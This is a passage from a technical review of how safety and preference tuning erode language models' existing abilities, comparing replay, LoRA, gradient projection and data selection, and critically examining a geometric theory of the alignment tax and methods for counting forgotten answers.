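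Replaying a greater variety of tasks improved retention, measured here as the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct. With medical exam questions (MedQA) as the new task, Cho and colleagues compared the full bank with two halves of it. The full bank raised retention to between 88.7% and 96.0%, depending on model size, which was 3 to 4.4 points above the better half. They also gave the model information about the new task and let it choose two of the four tasks to replay. At 4 billion parameters, retention was 95.7% with the model's choice and 92.9% with a random choice, but smaller models chose no better than chance.

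In these comparisons, replay examples were added to the new ones. In another test, Cho and colleagues fixed the total at 256 examples and used 59 of them for replay, with the frozen copy answering existing questions instead of writing its own. Replay reduced the loss on the worst-affected outside task from 1.56 points to 0.68, but it also reduced the gain on MedQA from 1.17 points to 0.49. With stored examples, the loss was 0.88 points and the gain was 0.98. The drop in MedQA gain with the frozen copy amounts to three or four questions per run, in two runs of at most 512 test questions, so the size of the trade-off is very uncertain. Some reduction in the gain is expected when the model sees 23% fewer new examples.

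Replay also works less well when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens of text per parameter. Strong replay then kept it from learning Spanish well, because it could not store both languages. Models with spare capacity learned Spanish with little forgetting. Preference tuning probably requires a model to store much less new information than learning a language does, so capacity may matter less there.

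None of these self-replay experiments used preference tuning. A frozen copy answers as the old model did, so if replay during alignment includes prompts on which developers want different behaviour, it will train the model to keep the behaviour they are trying to remove.

### Low-rank adapters

For language models, the most common form of parameter isolation is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Take a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices:

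W′ = W + (α/r) · BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling factor. The number r is the rank. A reduces the layer's input to r numbers, and B turns these into a correction to the layer's output. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

LoRA isolates parameters only loosely. Under strict isolation, the new weights would act only on the new task, but a LoRA adapter changes the output for nearly every prompt while it is switched on. Old abilities can therefore suffer even though the original weights stay fixed. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, but it also removes the new behaviour.

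In an influential early test, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics and measured forgetting on three tests of common sense and science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of programming problems and averaged 54.5% on the forgetting tests, while the model trained with LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4% and averaged 61.7%. With mathematics instruction data, the two methods had similar peak scores (64.2% for full fine-tuning and 63.4% for LoRA) and similar forgetting. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter.

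The title "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" suggests that LoRA may forget less than full fine-tuning only because it learns less. Biderman and colleagues compared the two methods at equal levels of learning and found that LoRA had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, while full fine-tuning did better for mathematics.

Later tests disagree on whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but could forget more at high learning rates. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found almost no difference with Qwen2.5-1.5B. When each method had corrected 27% of the model's wrong answers to medical questions, full fine-tuning had lost 46.5% of the earlier correct answers and LoRA had lost 50.4%. Marek and colleagues tested a model with 205 million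 parameters and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more.

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) challenged the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning by varying the learning rate for both methods. They reproduced the finding when they compared the methods only at the rate where each learned the most. But lowering the rate made full fine-tuning learn less and forget less too. For every LoRA model they trained on GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much, provided they used the same optimizer as in pretraining. They found the same advantage with Llama-2-7B, though only on mathematics, where full fine-tuning already had the better trade-off in 2024.

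Comparing LoRA with a single full fine-tuning run can make LoRA look more protective than it is. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), average forgetting on a sequence of language tasks was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA's final average accuracy was 59.5%, five points lower than with full fine-tuning, so it must have learned the tasks less well in the first place.

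LoRA still compares well with other adapters. Li, Lu and Liu (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for six such methods in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* and found that plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. LoRA can also be combined with the older remedies. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty on changes that matter to old data, much like EWC, and reduces forgetting by roughly four percentage points. Stronger penalties reduced or slowed learning.

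LoRA may work better for safety training than for code, if refusing harmful requests takes only a simple change to the model. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three 7- to 14-billion-parameter reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at mathematics, science and coding. LoRA made them about as safe and preserved most of their reasoning ability, even at rank 1.

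Their theory also describes what LoRA cannot learn. It covers a simple linear model whose new task is spread over about d directions. After training with rank r, the remaining error is at least

C · (1 − r/d),

where C is the error of a model that always outputs zero and r is smaller than d. If the task has four equally important directions, a rank-1 adapter leaves at least 75% of the error. A rank higher than the task needs can damage the old ability, but the damage is small if that ability is spread over many directions. So LoRA should work best when the new behaviour is simple and the old ability complex.

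Learning to refuse may be simple in this sense, but other parts of alignment, such as giving accurate advice or judging an ambiguous request, may not be. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested direct harmful requests but not jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. When they trained an ordinary instruction-following model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. They suggest that instruction following is less complex than reasoning and so easier to damage. However, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) recommends LoRA as a removable safety patch for instruction-tuned models, so it is unclear when LoRA fails on them.

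### Gradient projection

LoRA limits how many directions an update can use, but not which ones. Gradient projection restricts the update to directions that should not affect old abilities. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this older idea to safety training.

They start with a few small reference datasets, each representing an ability to protect. Let L_i be the loss on dataset i and g_i its gradient. For a small change Δ in the weights,

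L_i(θ + Δ) ≈ L_i(θ) + g_i · Δ.

The loss on that dataset stays the same, to first order, if g_i · Δ = 0. The update must therefore be perpendicular to every reference gradient, and so to the whole subspace that they span. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the reference gradients on small batches.
2. Convert them into perpendicular unit vectors u_1, u_2 and so on, dropping any that nearly repeat the others.
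3. At each training step, compute the safety gradient g and subtract the parts that lie along those vectors: g̃ = g − Σ_j (g · u_j) u_j.
4. Update the weights with θ ← θ − η g̃, where η is the learning rate.
5. After every K steps, compute the reference gradients again, because they change as the weights move.

The projected step still reduces the safety loss, by about η‖g̃‖², and Sun and colleagues prove that no other permitted direction reduces it faster. If the safety gradient lies entirely within the protected subspace, g̃ is zero and the model learns nothing from that batch. The projection keeps the reference loss from falling as well as from rising, so it also blocks steps that would have improved the protected abilities.

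A model with two weights makes this concrete. Let the safety loss be 5θ₁ and the reference loss −3θ₁ + 4θ₂ + 2(θ₁² + θ₂²), and start with both weights at zero. The safety gradient is (5, 0) and the reference gradient is (−3, 4), whose unit vector is (−0.6, 0.8). The safety gradient has a component of −3 along that vector, and subtracting it gives

g̃ = (5, 0) + 3 · (−0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.4).

With η = 0.1, the ordinary update is (−0.5, 0) and the projected update is (−0.32, −0.24).

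| Step | Change in safety loss | Change in reference loss | Reference cost per unit of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, ordinary | −2.50 | +2.00 | 0.8 |
| First step, projected | −1.60 | +0.32 | 0.2 |
| Second projected step, old reference gradient | −1.60 | +0.96 | 0.6 |
| Second projected step, new reference gradient | −0.84 | +0.17 | 0.2 |

The projected step gives up 36% of the safety improvement but avoids most of the damage. The remaining damage comes from the squared terms, which the first-order condition ignores. By the second step the old reference gradient is out of date, and using it triples the damage per unit of safety improvement. Recomputing the gradient restores the protection but halves the safety improvement. Lowering the learning rate without projection would not achieve the same thing, because an ordinary first step always does at least 0.6 units of damage per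 unit of safety improvement.

#### Results on two models

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. They used 200 helpful answers and 200 truthful answers as reference data. The projection therefore removed at most two directions from a space with billions of dimensions.

The reported average gain rose from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama. This gain is the average percentage change from the original model's score across ten benchmarks, which makes it hard to interpret. Four benchmarks measure safety and six measure other abilities, so a large positive average can hide an alignment tax. Averaging percentage changes also gives more weight to benchmarks with low starting scores.

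On Qwen, the largest part of the average gain comes from refusals of toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. These refusals rose from 16.0% to 63.6% with projection, which contributes almost 30 of the 42.74 points. But refusals were slightly higher without projection, so they do not explain why projection improved the average. Most of that improvement comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The original model answered 3.33% correctly, ordinary training reduced this to 0.53%, and projection kept it at 3.03%. This difference of 2.5 percentage points accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points that projection added to the average gain. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire increase.

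Averaging the raw scores separately for safety and for the other abilities makes the results clearer. The "general data" row is a replay baseline with 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback.

| Method (SFT, then DPO) | Qwen: safety | Qwen: other abilities | Llama: safety | Llama: other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Ordinary training | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
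| Weight averaging | 77.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 48.2 |
| LoRA | 89.2 | 42.9 | 80.1 | 32.8 |
| General data | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| Gradient projection | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

Projection looks good here too, recovering well over half of the lost ability on both models with almost no change in average safety. Much of the recovery comes from IFEval, which tests how well models follow explicit instructions. Qwen scored 64.0% on it with projection and 51.9% without. Sun and colleagues give no error bars, so small differences in the table may be noise.

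Replay and weight averaging kept nearly as much ability but lost much of the safety training. The Llama model trained with added general data refused only 17.6% of the toxic requests, barely more than the original model's 15.8%. The general data rewards helpful answers, so it may have taught the model to answer when the safety data taught it to refuse. The responses in that data were also not the model's own, so this baseline is weak evidence about replay with self-written responses.

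LoRA learned to refuse but damaged other abilities the most. Its learning rate was 100 times that of full fine-tuning, and *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA could forget more at high rates. The comparison would have been fairer if Sun and colleagues had tried several rates for each method.

Projection can reduce safety in ways that the averages don't show. On Llama, it lowered refusals of toxic requests from 59.4% to 45.8% but raised refusals of requests involving stereotypes from 72.6% to 88.1%. One of the two protected directions comes from examples of helpful answers, so protecting it may block part of what the model needs to learn to refuse. In a separate test on Qwen, however, an automated jailbreak succeeded in 24% of attempts after DPO with projection, compared with 54% after ordinary DPO.

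#### What the projection leaves unprotected

Protection against forgetting depends on the reference data. When Sun and colleagues used only helpful answers as reference data in DPO training on Qwen, the SimpleQA score stayed low at 1.94%. Using only truthful answers raised it to 3.17% but reduced IFEval to 61.7%, compared with 63.4% for both sets together. Protection can also spread in ways that the derivation does not predict. With SFT, using only 200 school mathematics problems as reference data kept SimpleQA at 3.44%. This spread is useful, but it means that one cannot tell from the choice of data which abilities will survive.

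The reference gradients also go out of date during training. Sun and colleagues recomputed them every 30 steps for SFT and every 5 for DPO. When they computed the gradients only once, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.02% with SFT and 1.50% with DPO, close to the results without projection. Computing the extra gradients lengthened SFT from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, still less than the 4 hours 5 minutes it took with general data.

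The first-order condition also gives little protection where the gradient is almost zero. In their analysis of forgetting, Liu and colleagues assume that a pretrained model is already near such a point, a minimum of its pretraining loss. Nearly all the damage there comes from the second-order term, which EWC tries to limit but the projection does not control. The same problem would arise if developers used text the model had just written as reference data, because the average gradient on a model's own samples is exactly zero. The reference data must therefore contain answers that the model does not yet predict well, although the abilities most worth protecting may be those it already has.

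## The view that alignment need not cost capability

On one view, preference tuning need not damage a model's old abilities. Whether it does would depend on the model's size, the training data and the objective, and with good choices the alignment tax could be zero or even negative. Penalties, replay and gradient projection are instead designed on the assumption that tuning does cause damage.

### Model size

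An early result of this kind came from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they chose the more helpful reply, and in others they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The team trained reward models on these choices, then used the reward models to tune language models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. They did not mix in pretraining text, a step that had recovered most of InstructGPT's lost performance.

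Across seven tests of language, knowledge and common sense, the small models got worse on average after preference tuning. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained only the question, and scored about the same as before when it also included solved examples. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was the only test on which the large models did worse than before tuning.

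The pattern was the same for code. Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python and gave them the same preference tuning, which contained almost no code. Scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell for the smaller models and rose for the larger ones. Forgetting cannot explain the larger models' gains. But the code model without preference tuning did slightly better still with a few code examples in its prompt, so preference tuning may mainly have made an existing skill easier to use.

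Bai and colleagues point to earlier findings that larger models learn from fewer examples and forget less. Their experiment allows two other explanations. The preference data came mostly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it resembled what the large models would already write. The multiple-choice prompts also listed the possible answers, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

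Size alone does not prevent the tax, since InstructGPT lost almost 18 points on SQuADv2 with 175 billion parameters. Size may not be necessary either, since the benchmark average of a 1.8-billion-parameter model did not change when Lu and colleagues ran plain DPO on it. The boundary that Bai and colleagues found at roughly 10 billion parameters probably reflects the models and recipe of 2022.

Larger models also showed less conflict between two goals of alignment, helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Multiplying the weight on harmlessness by ten cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in the largest one.

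### The case for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on a forum for alignment researchers, makes a broader argument from results like these. It defines the tax as negative when alignment makes a system more capable. Its main example is preference tuning, which every major developer adopted because the tuned models were so much more useful, including some developers that, according to the essay, probably care little about alignment. The essay compares GPT-4 with its base model and cites OpenAI's o1 models from 2024 as evidence that rewarding the steps of a model's reasoning improves both safety and problem-solving.

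The practical appeal is clear. Developers would adopt alignment that makes a model better even if they cared only about profit.

A commenter on the essay objected that preference tuning rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together, and that a model whose raters were told to ignore harm would probably be at least as capable. The commenter added that users already complain about refusals. The essayists replied that the difference between GPT-4 and its base model goes far beyond refusals. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because almost any competent post-training makes a base model more useful. To measure how the harmlessness part affects capability, one has to compare the aligned model with one that received the same amount of training for other goals. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026)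 reports an experiment with such a baseline, in which training on beneficial traits replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning. Its 53 evaluations measured alignment and related behaviour, however, so they do not show whether general capability fell.

The answer also depends on how the tax is defined. Kim and colleagues use a subtraction that counts a gain in capability as negative forgetting. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a method for making reasoning models safer, defines the tax as zero whenever reasoning does not get worse, so the tax can never be negative. Another commenter on the essay separated the average effect of alignment work on capability from the extra difficulty of building a safe advanced AI rather than a dangerous one. Alignment work could improve today's models while safe systems remained harder to build than dangerous ones.

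*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety varies in sign and averages close to zero. This doesn't settle whether alignment reduces capability, because those models differ in much more than their alignment training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data had a marginal effect on general capability, which the researchers hope to remove with small changes.

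### Lost reasoning in reasoning models

The strongest evidence against this view comes from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with s1.1-32B, an existing model that other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. That training had greatly improved the model's reasoning but raised its share of harmful answers to harmful questions from 16.7% to 60.4%.

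To restore safety, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They compared two datasets. DirectRefusal contains harmful questions, each followed by a fixed short thought and a refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of thought written by a larger DeepSeek reasoning model. AIME and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
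|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

After DirectRefusal, the model did worse than it had before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered scores by about 7 points on average and removed only half of the harmful answers. AIME has 30 questions, so the ten-point drop there is only three questions. But the loss on MATH500 after DirectRefusal is far too large to be noise.

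Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their results for two other models, tested only on GPQA, make this less certain. A DeepSeek model of the same size lost 15 points with DirectRefusal but only 1 with SafeChain. They suggest that SafeChain did little damage because a related model had written it. SafeChain was also less effective, reducing harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8 points with SafeChain, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. This loss of capability without any gain in safety looks more like the result of unsuitable data than of a conflict between safety and reasoning.

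DirectRefusal may do so much damage because it trains the model to think briefly, but brevity is probably not the whole explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off. The training method also matters, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman preserved most of the reasoning ability of smaller models by using LoRA. All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning on responses the models did not generate themselves. They show that a thousand examples can badly damage a model, but not that on-policy preference tuning would do as much damage.

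### Choosing the preference data

If the data determines much of the tax, developers could reduce it by leaving out the worst examples. Kim and colleagues tried this with DPO. Their method, BALIGN, gives each preference pair a risk score based on three features:

- The reference margin, which is the average log-probability per token that the reference model gives the preferred response, minus the same average for the rejected one. A large positive margin means that the model already has the preference and has little to learn from the pair. A large negative margin means that training must overturn a strong habit.
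- The difference in length between the two responses.
- The overlap in vocabulary between the pair and the kinds of text in general benchmarks.

The reason for the second feature lies in the DPO loss. Let r_w and r_l be the average changes in log-probability per token for the preferred and rejected responses. The quantity that DPO increases is then, up to the factor β,

m = (average of r_w and r_l) · (difference in length) + (r_w − r_l) · (average length).

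Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01. The margin m rises by 3 − 1 = 2, even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better. A large difference in length can therefore cause large updates that carry little information about quality.

To test the features, Kim and colleagues sorted a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements into fifths by each feature and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth separately. Training on the fifth with the lowest-risk reference margins lowered the model's average over five general benchmarks by 0.08 points. Training on the highest-risk fifth lowered it by 3.48 points, and the model also learned the preferences least well. Length differences had a weaker and less regular effect. Vocabulary overlap did not increase forgetting, but it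 reduced the alignment gain from 3.80 points in the lowest fifth to 1.67 in the highest. The lack of extra forgetting contradicts their theory's prediction that overlapping vocabulary makes the new training interfere with old abilities.

They then kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk, a little over 2,000. Each cell in the table gives forgetting, then alignment gain, both in percentage points.

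| Model and training goal | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

In all four cases, the selected pairs produced less forgetting and more alignment than the full dataset. Much of the improvement in retention came from training on less data. Training on a random 5% of the pairs achieved 58% to 97% of the reduction in forgetting, and selection mostly added alignment gain. The choice of pairs can still matter a great deal for forgetting. Selective DPO, a rival method that keeps the pairs that are easiest for a model to learn, also used 5% of the data, but it caused 5.18 points of forgetting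 in Llama's helpfulness training.

The alignment measure is the weak part of this study. It compares the total probabilities of the two responses in each pair, which depend partly on the responses' lengths. Even the best Llama model for harmlessness ranked only 56% of pairs correctly, up from 45%. Kim and colleagues did not report whether the models' own replies became safer.

The damage can also differ greatly from task to task. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on material from company filings, using a form of DPO with an added term that keeps the preferred response likely. Averaged over eight runs, accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting facts, by 3.52 at writing structured tool calls and by 30 at sorting questions into five categories. Most of the preference pairs favoured long analytical answers, while the sorting task requires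 a bare label, so the model may have learned a style that hurt its accuracy on that task. Yuan does not claim that three tasks are enough to show this. Lack of practice does not fully explain the differences, because accuracy fell more on tool calls, which the preference data included, than on fact extraction, which it did not.

### Safety and capability as directions

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) offers a theory of when such losses are avoidable. At each layer, a network represents a text as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction, v, makes behaviour safer, and that moving it in another, c, improves a particular capability. Both v and c are unit vectors, and α is the angle between them.

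Alignment shifts the representation by a vector δ. The safety gain is ΔS = v · δ and the change in capability is ΔC = c · δ. The KL penalty limits the size of δ. If all directions are penalized equally, its quadratic approximation gives the bound ‖δ‖ ≤ B.

The best possible trade-off follows in a few steps:

1. Only the part of δ in the plane of v and c affects either quantity, so we can ignore the rest.
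2. Choose axes so that c = (1, 0) and v = (cos α, sin α), and write δ = (ΔC, y).
3. The safety gain is then ΔC cos α + y sin α.
4. For a given ΔC, the budget allows y to be at most √(B² − ΔC²), and the largest y gives the most safety.

The frontier is therefore

ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²).

Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the part of v that lies within the space of capability directions. For a single capability, τ = cos² α. The largest safety gain that leaves capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ), or B sin α for a single capability. Gradient projection is meant to achieve this trade-off, although Sun and colleagues apply the constraint to weights instead of representations.

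With B = 1, the formula gives the following values.

| Angle α | Capability change at the largest safety gain | Largest safety gain with capability fixed | Largest safety gain if capability must rise by 0.5 | Tax rate τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

Using the whole budget along v always gives the largest safety gain, which is 1. At 60° this also raises capability by 0.5, so the tax is negative in the ordinary sense, while at 120° it lowers capability by 0.5. τ is 0.25 in both cases because squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the tax rate measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, but not whether improving one raises or lowers the other.

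At α = 0 the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so each unit of safety brings a unit of capability with it. Young is therefore mistaken to describe α = 0 as the case where the trade-off is unavoidable, and to say that at τ = 1 any safety gain requires a loss of capability. That description fits only α = 180°. τ = 1 does imply that safety cannot change unless at least one capability also changes. If v is a combination of several capability directions with positive weights, improving those capabilities also improves safety.

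The frontier formula keeps the sign of the cosine, and Young uses it to derive a "negative tax", in which improving a capability contributes to safety. To predict gains and losses, developers would need the cosine for each capability rather than its square, which loses the sign.

The formula also gives only the best result that a budget allows. Training can end anywhere below the frontier, so two datasets can reduce the same model's capability by very different amounts, as DirectRefusal and SafeChain did. Weight averaging, for example, falls below the frontier in this simplified picture because it moves a model back along a straight line. At 120°, moving halfway back from the safest point leaves a safety gain of 0.5 and a capability loss of 0.25, while the frontier allows a safety gain of 0.96 for the same loss.

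### Two safety goals at once

Young applies the same geometry to conflicts between safety goals, such as the one between helpfulness and harmlessness. Let ρ be the cosine between two safety directions, and let a and b be their cosines with a capability. If training holds that capability fixed, the effective cosine between the goals becomes

(ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If two unrelated goals (ρ = 0) affect the capability in opposite directions (a = 0.5, b = −0.5), protecting the capability raises their cosine from 0 to 0.33, making them partly compatible. Young claims that this always happens when a and b have opposite signs, but the proof works only if ρ − ab is not negative. With ρ = −0.8, a = 0.5 and b = −0.1, the cosine falls from −0.80 to −0.87, so the conflict gets worse. The claim can therefore fail for goals that already conflict strongly, which is where developers would most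 want it to hold.

### Model width

A network represents many more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features have to overlap a little. Young uses this to split the tax rate into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + R(d).

The first part, τ₀, comes from real connections between safety and a capability. Young's example is persuasive writing, which uses the same understanding of a reader as manipulation. Increasing the width would not remove this overlap. The second part comes from crowding. If m unrelated capabilities point in random directions and the width is d, the second part is about m/d. With 100 capabilities and a width of 4,096, that is 2.4%, and doubling the width halves it. If the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the width, the second part stays the same.

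A random direction is as likely to lie at 60° to v as at 120°, so crowding should help some capabilities by accident and harm others. R(d) measures the size of these side effects, not an average loss.

### What researchers have tested

Young leaves testing to future work and presents the links to earlier experiments as retrospective. One of these links is doubtful. Young says that Huang and colleagues found larger losses in reasoning than in other capabilities, but reasoning was the only capability they tested. Yuan notes that the uneven losses in the filings experiment could be an instance of the theory, but did not measure any angles.

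*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the angle. It derives a reasoning direction by comparing a model's internal states for correct and incorrect solutions, and a safety direction by comparing those for refusals and harmful replies. In Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the cosine between the two directions was negative throughout the middle and deep layers, with an average magnitude of about 0.13. Taken at face value, this corresponds to an angle of about 97° and a tax rate of 1.7%. Safety training could then achieve 99% of its largest gain without reducing reasoning ability.

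That is encouraging, but Zhu and colleagues studied the reverse problem. Training on harmless reasoning data roughly doubled the share of harmful requests that each of the two models fulfilled. This pattern of reduced safety with intact reasoning did not appear in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model or in small models from two other developers. Zhu and colleagues' reasoning direction also differs from Young's, which is the direction that raises a capability score fastest.

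The assumption of a single safety direction is disputed. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that useful and harmful prompts activate directions that overlap more than chance would predict, and finds no distinct set of safety directions in either weights or activations. The overlap is compatible with the theory, since it only rules out an angle of 90°. But the angle can be measured only if a stable direction separates safe from unsafe behaviour.

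A real test would measure the angles before alignment, predict the change on each task and compare the predictions with the results. Neither Yuan nor Zhu and colleagues did this. The prediction about width is also untested. Bai and colleagues found that losses shrink with size, which resembles the prediction, but their losses turned into gains, which a squared tax rate cannot represent. Young proposes plotting the tax on each task against width across a family of models. The results would be hard to interpret because the models in a family can also differ in depth and pretraining, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out for Qwen2.5.

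## What a drop in benchmark scores shows

The experiments so far have mostly counted a lower benchmark score as a lost ability, but a score can fall for other reasons. Each possible reason has a test that would identify it:

| Reason for the lower score | Test |
|---|---|
| The knowledge is gone | Retrain the model briefly on some of the old questions and test it on others. The score stays low. |
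| The model no longer brings the knowledge out | The same retraining, or a different prompt, restores the score. |
| The format has changed, or the model refuses | Score the answers again with a rule that ignores format, and count refusals separately. |
| Developers intended the change | Compare the change with aims written down before training, and ask the model explicitly for the old behaviour. |

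Lost knowledge is the hardest cause of a drop in scores to establish. If the score recovers, the knowledge was still there, but a score that stays low does not prove the knowledge is gone, because the attempt at recovery may have been too weak.

### Counting lost and gained answers

An average score can also hide lost correct answers, because new correct answers offset them. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four other tasks. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 points. With 512 questions per task and two training runs, that is about 146 answers lost and 148 gained out of 4,096.

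These percentages are shares of all the questions. As a share of the questions answered correctly before training, the loss would be about 4.5% for a model that started at 80% accuracy and 8.9% for one that started at 40%. The training was SFT, not preference tuning. Cho and colleagues note that such counts do not prove that training erased any knowledge.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of counting to almost 30 pairs of models, before and after some stage of training. They counted single answers because learning one fact, such as the name of a US president, does not make up for forgetting another.

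They also corrected for guessing. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of k options at random. Wrong guesses are then k − 1 times as common as lucky ones, so a model with accuracy a gets a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. Their estimate of the right-to-wrong changes caused by luck is

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after).

They subtract this from the raw share of lost answers, stopping at zero, and subtract the same amount from the gains. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, F_chance is 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 2%, so a raw loss of 10% becomes 8%. (They give about 6% for this example, which does not match their formula.)

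The correction is rough. Suppose a model knows half the answers to a set of four-option questions, guesses the rest at random, and takes the test twice with no training in between. By luck alone, 9.4% of its answers will go from right to wrong (0.5 × 1/4 × 3/4). The formula subtracts only 4.7%, because it doesn't account for the model guessing on the same questions both times. If the model instead repeats its earlier guesses, no answers change, but the formula still subtracts 4.7%.

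Running an unchanged model twice would measure this noise directly. A rough estimate comes from INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Harmon and colleagues think its training left largely unchanged, which lost 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4%. The changes after instruction tuning were much larger. The table shows the corrected shares, relative to each model's base model.

| Instruction-tuned model | Answers lost | Answers gained |
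|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |

Every model gained more than it lost overall, but the balance varied by subject. Qwen2.5-32B gained 15.9% and lost 4.5% in mathematics, but gained only 3.0% and lost 15.2% on questions about culture. The culture group contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, so it provides little evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

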